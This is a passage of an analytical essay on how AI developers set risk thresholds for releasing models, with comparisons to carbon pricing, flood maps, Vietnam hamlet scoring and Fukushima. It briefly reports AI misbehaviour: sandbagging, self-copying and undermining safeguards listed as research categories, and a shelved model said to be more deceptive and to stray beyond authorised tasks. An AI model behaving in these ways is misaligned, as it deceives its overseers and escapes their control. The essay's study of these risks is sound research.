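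OpenAI placed some dangers that did not meet the conditions in "Research Categories". These included long-range autonomy, sandbagging, a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and its ability to undermine safeguards, all of which bear on loss of control. OpenAI committed to studying how these abilities might cause harm and to developing better tests for them. But it set no High or Critical thresholds for them, so under the framework no result in these categories automatically required new safeguards or delayed a release.

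There is a reasonable case for this rule. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company can interpret the threshold however it likes, and staff may spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on better tests. But the rule makes the strength of a precaution depend on how well the danger can be measured. It makes sense to give a danger little protection if it is unlikely, but under this rule a danger might also get little protection because researchers do not yet know how to test for it, which is not a good reason.

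Within the risk categories it tracked, OpenAI did take precautions when the evidence was inconclusive. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other tools, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under a provision on marginal risk, the framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the situation had changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

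OpenAI has since held back a model over problems that were not tracked categories in the April 2025 framework. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised. A company can therefore stop a release over a danger it cannot express as a probability of catastrophe, if it has a standard for acceptable behaviour and is willing to enforce it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

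### Margins for error

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. To deal with some of the uncertainty, the company sets the alert thresholds in its tests low enough to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model does reach one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public.

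Google DeepMind also used that revision to add a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework and left it to other policies. Both companies knew that persuasion was hard to test, but they disagreed about whether such a risk belonged in their frameworks.

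The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly calls for a safety margin. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. It can use numbers, words, or something in between, such as a risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and severity. The company must also set criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of capability, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

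The safety margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and users finding a way around the safeguards. If a company's threshold is a score of 60% on some test, and its past tests have understated models' abilities by as much as 15 points, it might apply the safeguards at 45%. Without a meaningful score, the margin is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic left a margin of this kind when it rated the misalignment risk "low" although its arguments supported "very low", but nobody can say how much error that would cover.

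### Flexible rules and moving thresholds

The companies' frameworks do badly against the standards of other dangerous industries. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria that covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. Some criteria, such as stating in numbers how much risk the company will tolerate, are hard to apply to dangers that nobody can quantify. But a company can say who has the power to stop a release even without a good benchmark. The range of scores also suggests that many companies could improve by copying their rivals.

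Critics of the flexible approach worry most about what happens when a model gets close to a threshold. Thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or otherwise ignore it. The point of deciding in advance was to bind the company when it most wants to release a model. Thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, "especially in response to a pending event".

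Anthropic changed two thresholds in the months before its August report. One concerns help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may already give such groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic said the revision tracks the danger better. In an outside review of the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests for this threshold with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

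The other change concerned the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, a year would bring two years' worth of progress, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the speed of progress is far more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

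In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives little sign of that. This argument is sensible, but it also means that research could come to depend heavily on AI without the company ever reporting that it had crossed the threshold.

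The evidence for this threshold has been thin. In February most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR. METR (2026) found that the company's argument did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. By August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic still judged that the threshold had not been reached, but was less confident than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

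Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models it considers past the threshold. An outside review is automatically required only when a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important evidence. Anthropic therefore decides whether these constraints apply to it, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

Anthropic has replied to its critics that its earlier, stricter rules were strict about the wrong things. It found lists of required safeguards for future models "overly rigid", and it prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. It publishes its safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it. It also concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties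 to decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic has begun to allow outside review before its policy requires it, at first on restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The company provided much more internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

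## What does an expected-value threshold need in order to work?

An expected-value threshold turns a release decision into arithmetic. If p₁ and h₁ are the probability and harm of the first bad outcome, p₂ and h₂ those of the second, and B is the benefit, the rule is:

release if p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … < B

When one outcome dominates, dividing the benefit by the harm gives the break-even probability, at which the expected loss equals the benefit:

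break-even probability = B ÷ h

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, and the disaster that people fear would cost $10 trillion. The break-even probability of disaster is then 1 in 1,000. The developer only needs to know whether the actual probability is above or below that figure. If the most pessimistic credible estimate were 1 in 10,000, everyone could agree to release the model while disagreeing about the odds. The rule can't settle the decision when credible estimates fall on both sides of break-even.

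The developer also has to express benefits and harms in the same unit, which usually means putting a price on lives. It also has to count only the benefits and harms that depend on the release.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other fields often compare a risk with a fixed limit instead of a benefit. American and European rules for large airliners require any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them, which gave each a limit of one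 per billion hours.

Engineers can't fly a new airliner for a billion hours to check its failure rate, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can test. If three computers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines fixed limits with a comparison of costs and benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is generally intolerable, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly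 more than it is worth. If 1,000 workers each face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a new guard rail would halve it, the rail would prevent 0.05 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £100,000 a year. The company could not refuse to install the rail merely because it cost £120,000 a year, since that is not grossly more than the benefit.

AI law sets a size of harm but no maximum probability, so it provides only half of an expected-value threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes a benchmark from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

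### Two experts, one decision

Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which had a break-even probability of 1 in 1,000, asks two experts how likely the disaster is. One says 1 in 100,000 and the other says 1 in 10. Even if the developer trusts them equally, it has to choose how to combine their answers.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected loss | Compared with the $10 billion benefit |
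|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 5% | $500 billion | 50 times as large |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | $10 billion | equal |
| Geometric mean of the odds | about 0.105% | $10.5 billion | 5% larger |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, the developer multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. The last row uses the same calculation on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' answers are the same in every row, so whether the release looks reckless or roughly neutral depends only on the method.

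Each method can be defended. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert is right about the danger and the developer has no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 1 in 10, and this possibility accounts for almost all the expected loss. To justify release, the developer would have to give the pessimist less than 1% of the weight. The geometric mean treats both experts as having misjudged the order of magnitude, and falls halfway between their estimates on a logarithmic scale. Taking the geometric mean of the odds also has an advantage that the arithmetic mean lacks. If both experts learn the same fact and agree on what it implies, the result is the same whether the developer combines their views before or after they update. But under geometric pooling, if one expert puts the risk at zero, the combined estimate is zero whatever the others say.

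The result also depends on which experts the developer asks. If the developer adds a second optimist who also says 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean falls to about 1 in 4,600 and the expected loss falls to $2.2 billion, so the model passes easily. With the arithmetic mean, the expected loss is still 33 times the benefit.

Even a large panel of experts may not supply the numbers the rule requires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if current trends continued. They still put it above 5% in all 24 areas with practical safeguards. The survey's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a life is worth $10 million, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times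 the $100 billion example. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of $10 billion or $1 trillion.

### Building an estimate from steps

Researchers can break a disaster into steps and ask experts for the probability of each step, rather than of the whole disaster. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement because many of the risks have no precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement in a similar way to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

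The most detailed attempt so far concerns cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Each has the same basic form:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They started with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, they assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. To succeed, a group has to complete every step, such as getting into the network, spreading through it, copying files and encrypting them. Multiplying the chances for each step gave each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the annual loss was about $102 million.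 As a check, they calculated that if ransomware criminals everywhere earned as much as these groups, they would take in about $600 million a year in total, not far from the $813 million in ransoms that the data firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

Next they used two benchmarks to estimate how much AI would change each number. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench tests AI on real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that an AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated quantities such as how likely an attacker would be to get through a given step and how many groups would make the attempt. For small-business ransomware, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them, and then revised them. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to supply 50 sets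 of estimates.

That was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts and supplied the estimates for all nine scenarios. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them together to produce a spread of possible losses.

The AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average, so some of that fall may be an artefact.

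For small-business ransomware, the simulated experts' results varied 200-fold, from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. The human experts expected a much larger increase, in places more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The average of the human experts' results was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results. An expected-value threshold uses that average, so the decision would depend mostly on the worst quarter of the results, where the experts had the least evidence.

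Some of the links between benchmarks and crime were weak. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how much AI would help a gang extract a ransom, because some of its puzzles involve cryptography and stronger encryption might make victims more willing to pay. They acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for this. They also assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard, and did not account for improvements in defences. They advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, but thought the models could be useful for ranking risks and helping experts see where they disagreed.

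### Problems with the models

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. One problem was that most models treat their inputs as independent. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so treating the two as independent can make the risk look too low, as with the linked terms in Anthropic's equation for misalignment. Murray and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, because a model with five inputs has 10 pairs and one with ten inputs has 45.

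Most models also describe one attack against one fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. To replace vague thresholds with measurable probabilities of harm, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The network can include defences, but in its standard form it can't represent this mutual adaptation.

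The workshop's concern about coverage is especially serious for a release threshold. Nobody can model every way that AI might cause harm, so the total from the modeled scenarios may be only a lower limit on the risk. Developers can still use a lower limit to decide which danger to tackle first, or to prove that a model is too dangerous if the limit is already above the threshold. But they can't use a limit below the threshold to prove that a model is safe enough.

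These catastrophes have not happened, so researchers can't check their predictions against outcomes. Using AI systems as experts is circular because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose danger is being assessed. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions and averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, but AI risk models have no comparable record. If several models agree about which safeguard would help most, that is useful even if they disagree about the total loss, but a threshold requires an estimate of that total.

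### Where the numbers settle the question

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn these methods into limits that every developer could share. By July 2026 the best AI models were solving about 93% of Cybench, so the team replaced it with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Cybench had been a main input to the nine cyber models less than a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

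They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that publicly releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. Their reference limit was $1 billion, taken from the state laws. The added harm is proportional to the starting estimate, so it would be about $13.6 billion at the low end of the range and $136 billion at the high end. Public release would therefore exceed the limit anywhere in that tenfold range.

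The method gave a less clear answer about restricted release to approved users. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Restricted release stayed within the limit under the central estimate but could exceed it near the top of the range. The calculation also used the researchers' own guesses about how well screening and monitoring work.

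Even the clearer result is open to doubt. The law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, but the estimate adds up a year of crimes, most of them small. About 73% of the added harm came from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders may benefit most from AI, and the calculation included no benefit to defenders. Leaving those crimes out still gives $18 billion, well above the limit. The result also depends on which limit is used. A model that brought $100 billion a year in benefits would fail a $1 billion limit but pass a test that compared the $67.9 billion in added harm with those benefits.

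Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger on demonstrated capability rather than on the dollar estimate of harm. They recommend stronger safeguards once tests reliably show that a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, and say this recommendation would stand even if the estimate changed. In their view, expected harm helps explain why a capability threshold belongs at a certain level, and the release decision needs further review.

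They found no defensible limit for biological weapons. The formula is the same, but there have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, nobody has measured the chance of completing one, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

Experts disagree even about the structure of the calculation, including how many ways an attacker has to complete each stage. If an attacker must get through every stage, one very difficult stage keeps the total risk low, however much AI helps with the others. But having several ways to complete a stage makes it less difficult. If an attacker could try three independent ways of obtaining a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of obtaining it would be about 27%.

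### When expected losses have no limit

The rule also requires the sum of probability times harm to be finite. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion, which contributes $10 million to the expected loss. If each successive loss is ten times larger and 20 times less likely, the next contributions are $5 million, $2.5 million and so on, and the total approaches $20 million. If each is only five times less likely, the next contributions are $20 million, $40 million, $80 million and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become less likely this slowly.

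In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that something similar can happen even though nobody can lose more than everything. Weitzman called the result the "dismal theorem". A simplified version runs as follows:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that if consumption falls to a fraction c of its present level, the value of a little more rises to c^(−η), where η is a positive number. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.
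2. Let y be the logarithm of c. The value of an extra dollar is then e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls.
3. If y followed a bell curve whose width we knew, terrible outcomes would become unlikely faster than the value of an extra dollar grew. The average value would be finite.
4. In reality, we have to estimate the width from limited data, and the true width may be larger. Averaging over the possibilities produces a curve with fatter tails, in which the probability of a very low y shrinks only like a power of y.
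5. Exponential growth eventually outruns any such power, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures.

More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. Weitzman kept the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, related to the value people place on staying alive. The result depends heavily on the level of that floor. Weitzman was writing about climate change, but included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers that might be comparable.

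William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. Nordhaus found the second condition implausible, because it implies that society would pay any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin. But he agreed with Weitzman on the important point that much depends on the choice of probability distribution.

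Nordhaus's reply makes the calculation workable, but someone still has to choose the worst case. With a $10 billion benefit and a $10 trillion harm, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. If the disaster were human extinction, and the developer valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the harm would be $80 quadrillion and the break-even probability would be 1 in 8 million. Counting future generations would lower it further. Current evidence about AI isn't enough to tell a risk of 1 in 8 million from one of 1 in 80 million.

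Murray and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, because damage from cyberattacks probably has a fat tail and experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that losses will exceed a given amount. This avoids an infinite average, but someone then has to decide how large a probability to accept.

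### Can anyone avoid using a probability?

Defenders of expected value can accept all of these difficulties and still object that a developer that won't state a probability must still decide whether to release the model, and so relies on one implicitly. In the earlier example, a developer that cares only about expected value acts as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 1,000 if it releases the model, and above that if it holds the model back.

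Writing down an estimate lets other people see it and dispute it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess", and update it as they learn more. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found no process in any of them for estimating probabilities. They want each company to estimate the total risk, including the chance that it has overlooked a danger or failed to detect one, and to halt whenever the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefit.

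Collman and colleagues use persuasion as their example. Anthropic had left it out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They reply that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding does not. They also hold up NASA as a model because it publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, though these have sometimes been badly wrong.

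*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), by the philosopher Adam Elga, gives a more formal argument for using a single number. Suppose all you can say is that the chance of some event is between 10% and 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, then a second bet that wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But the first bet looks bad if the chance is 80%, and the second looks bad if it is 10%, so you might reasonably turn down both and miss the guaranteed profit. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

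Philosophers and statisticians who use sets of probabilities, among them Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, deny that a choice reveals a single number. Releasing the model shows at most that the developer was willing to act as if the probability were below 1 in 1,000. It doesn't show whether the developer believed 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million, or had any definite belief. If the evidence supports any probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, these philosophers and statisticians would report the whole range. Other people can criticise and correct a range just as they can a single figure. A range also shows how little the developer knows, which a single figure doesn't show because someone who has studied a risk for years and someone who has just guessed might both say 1 in 1,000.

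They can answer Elga too. If you know that both bets are coming, you can see that together they win $5 whatever happens, and accept both. The difficulty remains if the second bet comes as a surprise.

Using a set of estimates may not lead to a decision. If the two experts' estimates are the ends of the set, the expected loss from release runs from $100 million to $1 trillion, and the $10 billion benefit falls within that range. The developer then needs another rule, such as judging each option by its worst result. It also has to decide whose estimates belong in the set. If it dismisses the pessimist as not credible, the only estimate left is 1 in 100,000, and the model passes.

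## Where have probability and expected-value rules failed?

Governments and companies used estimated odds and scores to make dangerous decisions long before frontier AI, and in several cases we know the outcome.

### The price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, that one more ton of carbon dioxide will do over the centuries it affects the climate. Regulators can use it as an expected-value threshold. Leaving other benefits aside, a regulation that costs $40 per ton prevented passes if the social cost of carbon is $50 and fails if it is $30.

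In 2010 a US government working group ran three computer models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, which link emissions to warming and warming to lost output. It settled on a central value of $21 a ton. An update in 2013 raised this to $33. For emissions in 2015, the year *Omitted Damages* (Howard 2014) uses, the update raised the value from $24 to $37.

The economist Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called such models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". His main target was the damage function, the formula that turns warming into economic loss. DICE used this one:

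output with warming = output without warming ÷ (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

T is the rise in temperature, and the modellers choose π₁ and π₂. Pindyck wrote that neither theory nor data could supply those two numbers. Nordhaus, who created DICE, had supported his choice by citing a United Nations climate report that estimated the loss from 4°C of warming at 1–5% of output, but that range came from a survey of models like his.

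The shape of the damage curve matters most at high temperatures, where there is no evidence. Suppose 2°C of warming costs 2% of output. If the loss grows with the square of the temperature, 6°C costs 18%, and if it grows with the cube, 6°C costs 54%. At 1°C the two curves differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, so it is hard to tell them apart using today's data. Economists have studied how weather affects harvests and deaths, but nobody has observed an economy after 5°C of warming.

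Pindyck found similar freedom in two other inputs. One is the discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today. In the simplest case it is

R = δ + ηg

where δ is how much less people value welfare merely because it comes later, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and g is economic growth per person. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review, used roughly zero and 1. With growth of 2% a year, the rates are 5.5% and 2%. A loss of $1,000 a century from now then counts as about $5 for Nordhaus and $138 for Stern. Partly for this reason, Nordhaus arrived at a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less, and Stern at more than $200.

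The other input is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Without feedbacks, such as extra water vapour trapping more heat, it would warm by about 1.2°C. With them, the warming in °C is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the strength of the feedbacks. If f is 0.6, the planet warms by 3°C. If that estimate of f is 0.2 too high, the true figure is 2°C, but if it is 0.2 too low, the true figure is 6°C. The working group did give climate sensitivity a probability distribution. Pindyck thought even this assumed too much, because nobody knows the distribution of f.

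Official values have since changed much more. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and used values of about $1 to $7. The Biden administration returned to a worldwide figure, $51, in 2021. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted $190, using newer models and a discount rate of 2%. The same models gave $120 at a rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Ignoring inflation, a regulation that cost $40 a ton would have failed a cost-benefit test in 2010 and 2018 but passed in 2021.

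In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare and the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. The EPA estimates that ending the vehicle standards will save Americans money. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August by the research institute Resources for the Future, puts the cost to Americans at more than $700 billion over 25 years. In November the institute estimated that extra air pollution from repealing the vehicle and power-plant standards would cause about $780 billion in harm on top of the lost climate benefits.

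Nobody yet knows which carbon price was closest to the truth, so none has been proved wrong. The main problems were that the inputs could support almost any answer and that institutions presented a single central figure. Newer damage estimates have a firmer basis. One model in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) adds up damage by sector, including agriculture and mortality, across 184 countries. But any damage function is still hard to extend to 2300, because many of the original studies stop at 2100.

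Pindyck still wanted to use probability. He proposed rough estimates of the chance and size of a climate catastrophe, as analysts had made for nuclear war. He thought the benefit of avoiding one, if large, could justify strict limits on emissions. In the meantime, he saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the official $21 or $33, which governments could adjust later.

### Houston's floods

American flood policy uses a probability threshold. The Federal Emergency Management Agency maps land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year, often called the 100-year floodplain. Buyers there need flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage, and communities in the national insurance programme have to regulate new buildings there. Federal rules require much less outside the floodplain.

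A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The yearly chance is hard to estimate. A 50-year record has about a 60% chance of containing no 100-year flood, so engineers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. They also have to assume that the future will resemble the past. The negotiators who divided up the Colorado River made the same assumption after some unusually wet years.

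Houston flooded severely in May 2015, in April 2016, and in August 2017 during Hurricane Harvey. News reports called all three "500-year floods". The storms hit different parts of a large area hardest, so the three floods were less surprising than three in a row at one place, which would have a 1 in 125 million chance if the chance each year were 1 in 500. If the area contained 100 places that flooded independently, there would be an 18% chance in a given year that at least one would have a 500-year flood.

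Better evidence that the standard was wrong came in 2018, when the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration updated its rainfall statistics for Texas, some of which dated from the 1960s. It raised the 100-year rainfall for parts of Houston from about 13 inches in a day to about 18. Rain that planners had expected once a century was now a 25-year event, with a 4% chance each year instead of 1%. If floods followed the same pattern, the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage would be 71% instead of 26%.

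Harvey flooded more than 150,000 homes in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and about two-thirds of them were outside the 100-year floodplain. Many of the owners had no flood insurance. Even perfect maps would have left some of these homes outside the floodplain, because Harvey dropped far more rain than any 100-year standard allows for. But the maps also focused on rivers, streams and the coast, so they missed many places where rain overwhelmed the drains.

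The flood probabilities used in Houston were wrong because the rainfall records were old, the climate was warming, and developers had paved over land that used to absorb water. The rule made matters worse by turning an uncertain estimate into a line on a map. A house a few feet outside the line had nearly the same risk as one just inside, but its owner could easily conclude from the map that it was safe. From 2018 Houston required new houses in the floodplain to stand two feet above the estimated 500-year flood level, a standard that still relied on estimated frequencies but left more room for error.

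### Scoring villages in Vietnam

The US military and South Vietnam's government were fighting the communist Viet Cong for control of the countryside, but they had no front line by which to measure progress. In 1967 they introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. Each month, American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators. Half covered security, such as Viet Cong activity and the strength of local defences, and the rest covered government and development, such as schools and health care. Each hamlet's average determined its grade, from A to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Officials counted people in hamlets graded A, B or C as "relatively secure".

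Averaging allowed good marks for development to hide poor security. If a D is worth 2 points and a B is worth 4, a hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators averages 3. That is a C, so its people count as relatively secure.

At the end of 1967 the system rated about 67% of the population as living in relatively secure areas, and American officials cited the figure as evidence of progress. A few weeks later, communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet Offensive, and the score fell to about 60%. It then recovered, reaching 93% of the rural population by 1970, five years before South Vietnam collapsed.

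An adviser might be responsible for about 50 hamlets. Most advisers spoke little Vietnamese, and many left after a year. They also knew their superiors wanted to see progress. They could count schools and militia posts more easily than they could find out whom the villagers supported or who controlled a hamlet after dark.

The army tried to fix this in 1970 with a revised version that replaced many of the judgements with more factual questions. A computer combined the answers using weights the advisers did not know, which made it harder to aim for a particular grade. The records also contained real information, and political scientists later used them to study where violence occurred.

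Even perfectly accurate hamlet grades might not have predicted whether South Vietnam would survive. By the 1970s North Vietnam's regular army had replaced guerrillas in the villages as the main threat, and it conquered the South with tanks and artillery. Flawed inputs and pressure on the people who supplied them were part of the problem, but the larger mistake was to treat control of hamlets as a measure of success in the war.

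### The wave at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 1966, it designed the plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. That was the height of a wave that reached a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, which seemed a generous margin. By 2009 TEPCO had raised its design figure to 6.1 metres.

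A higher estimate already existed. In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast, including stretches with no record of one. It put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and calculated that the water could reach 15.7 metres.

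TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's assumption. They asked a society of civil engineers to study it and left the plant's defences unchanged in the meantime. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on March 7, 2011. Four days later, an earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the area around the main reactors to about 14 to 15 metres above sea level. The flooding knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

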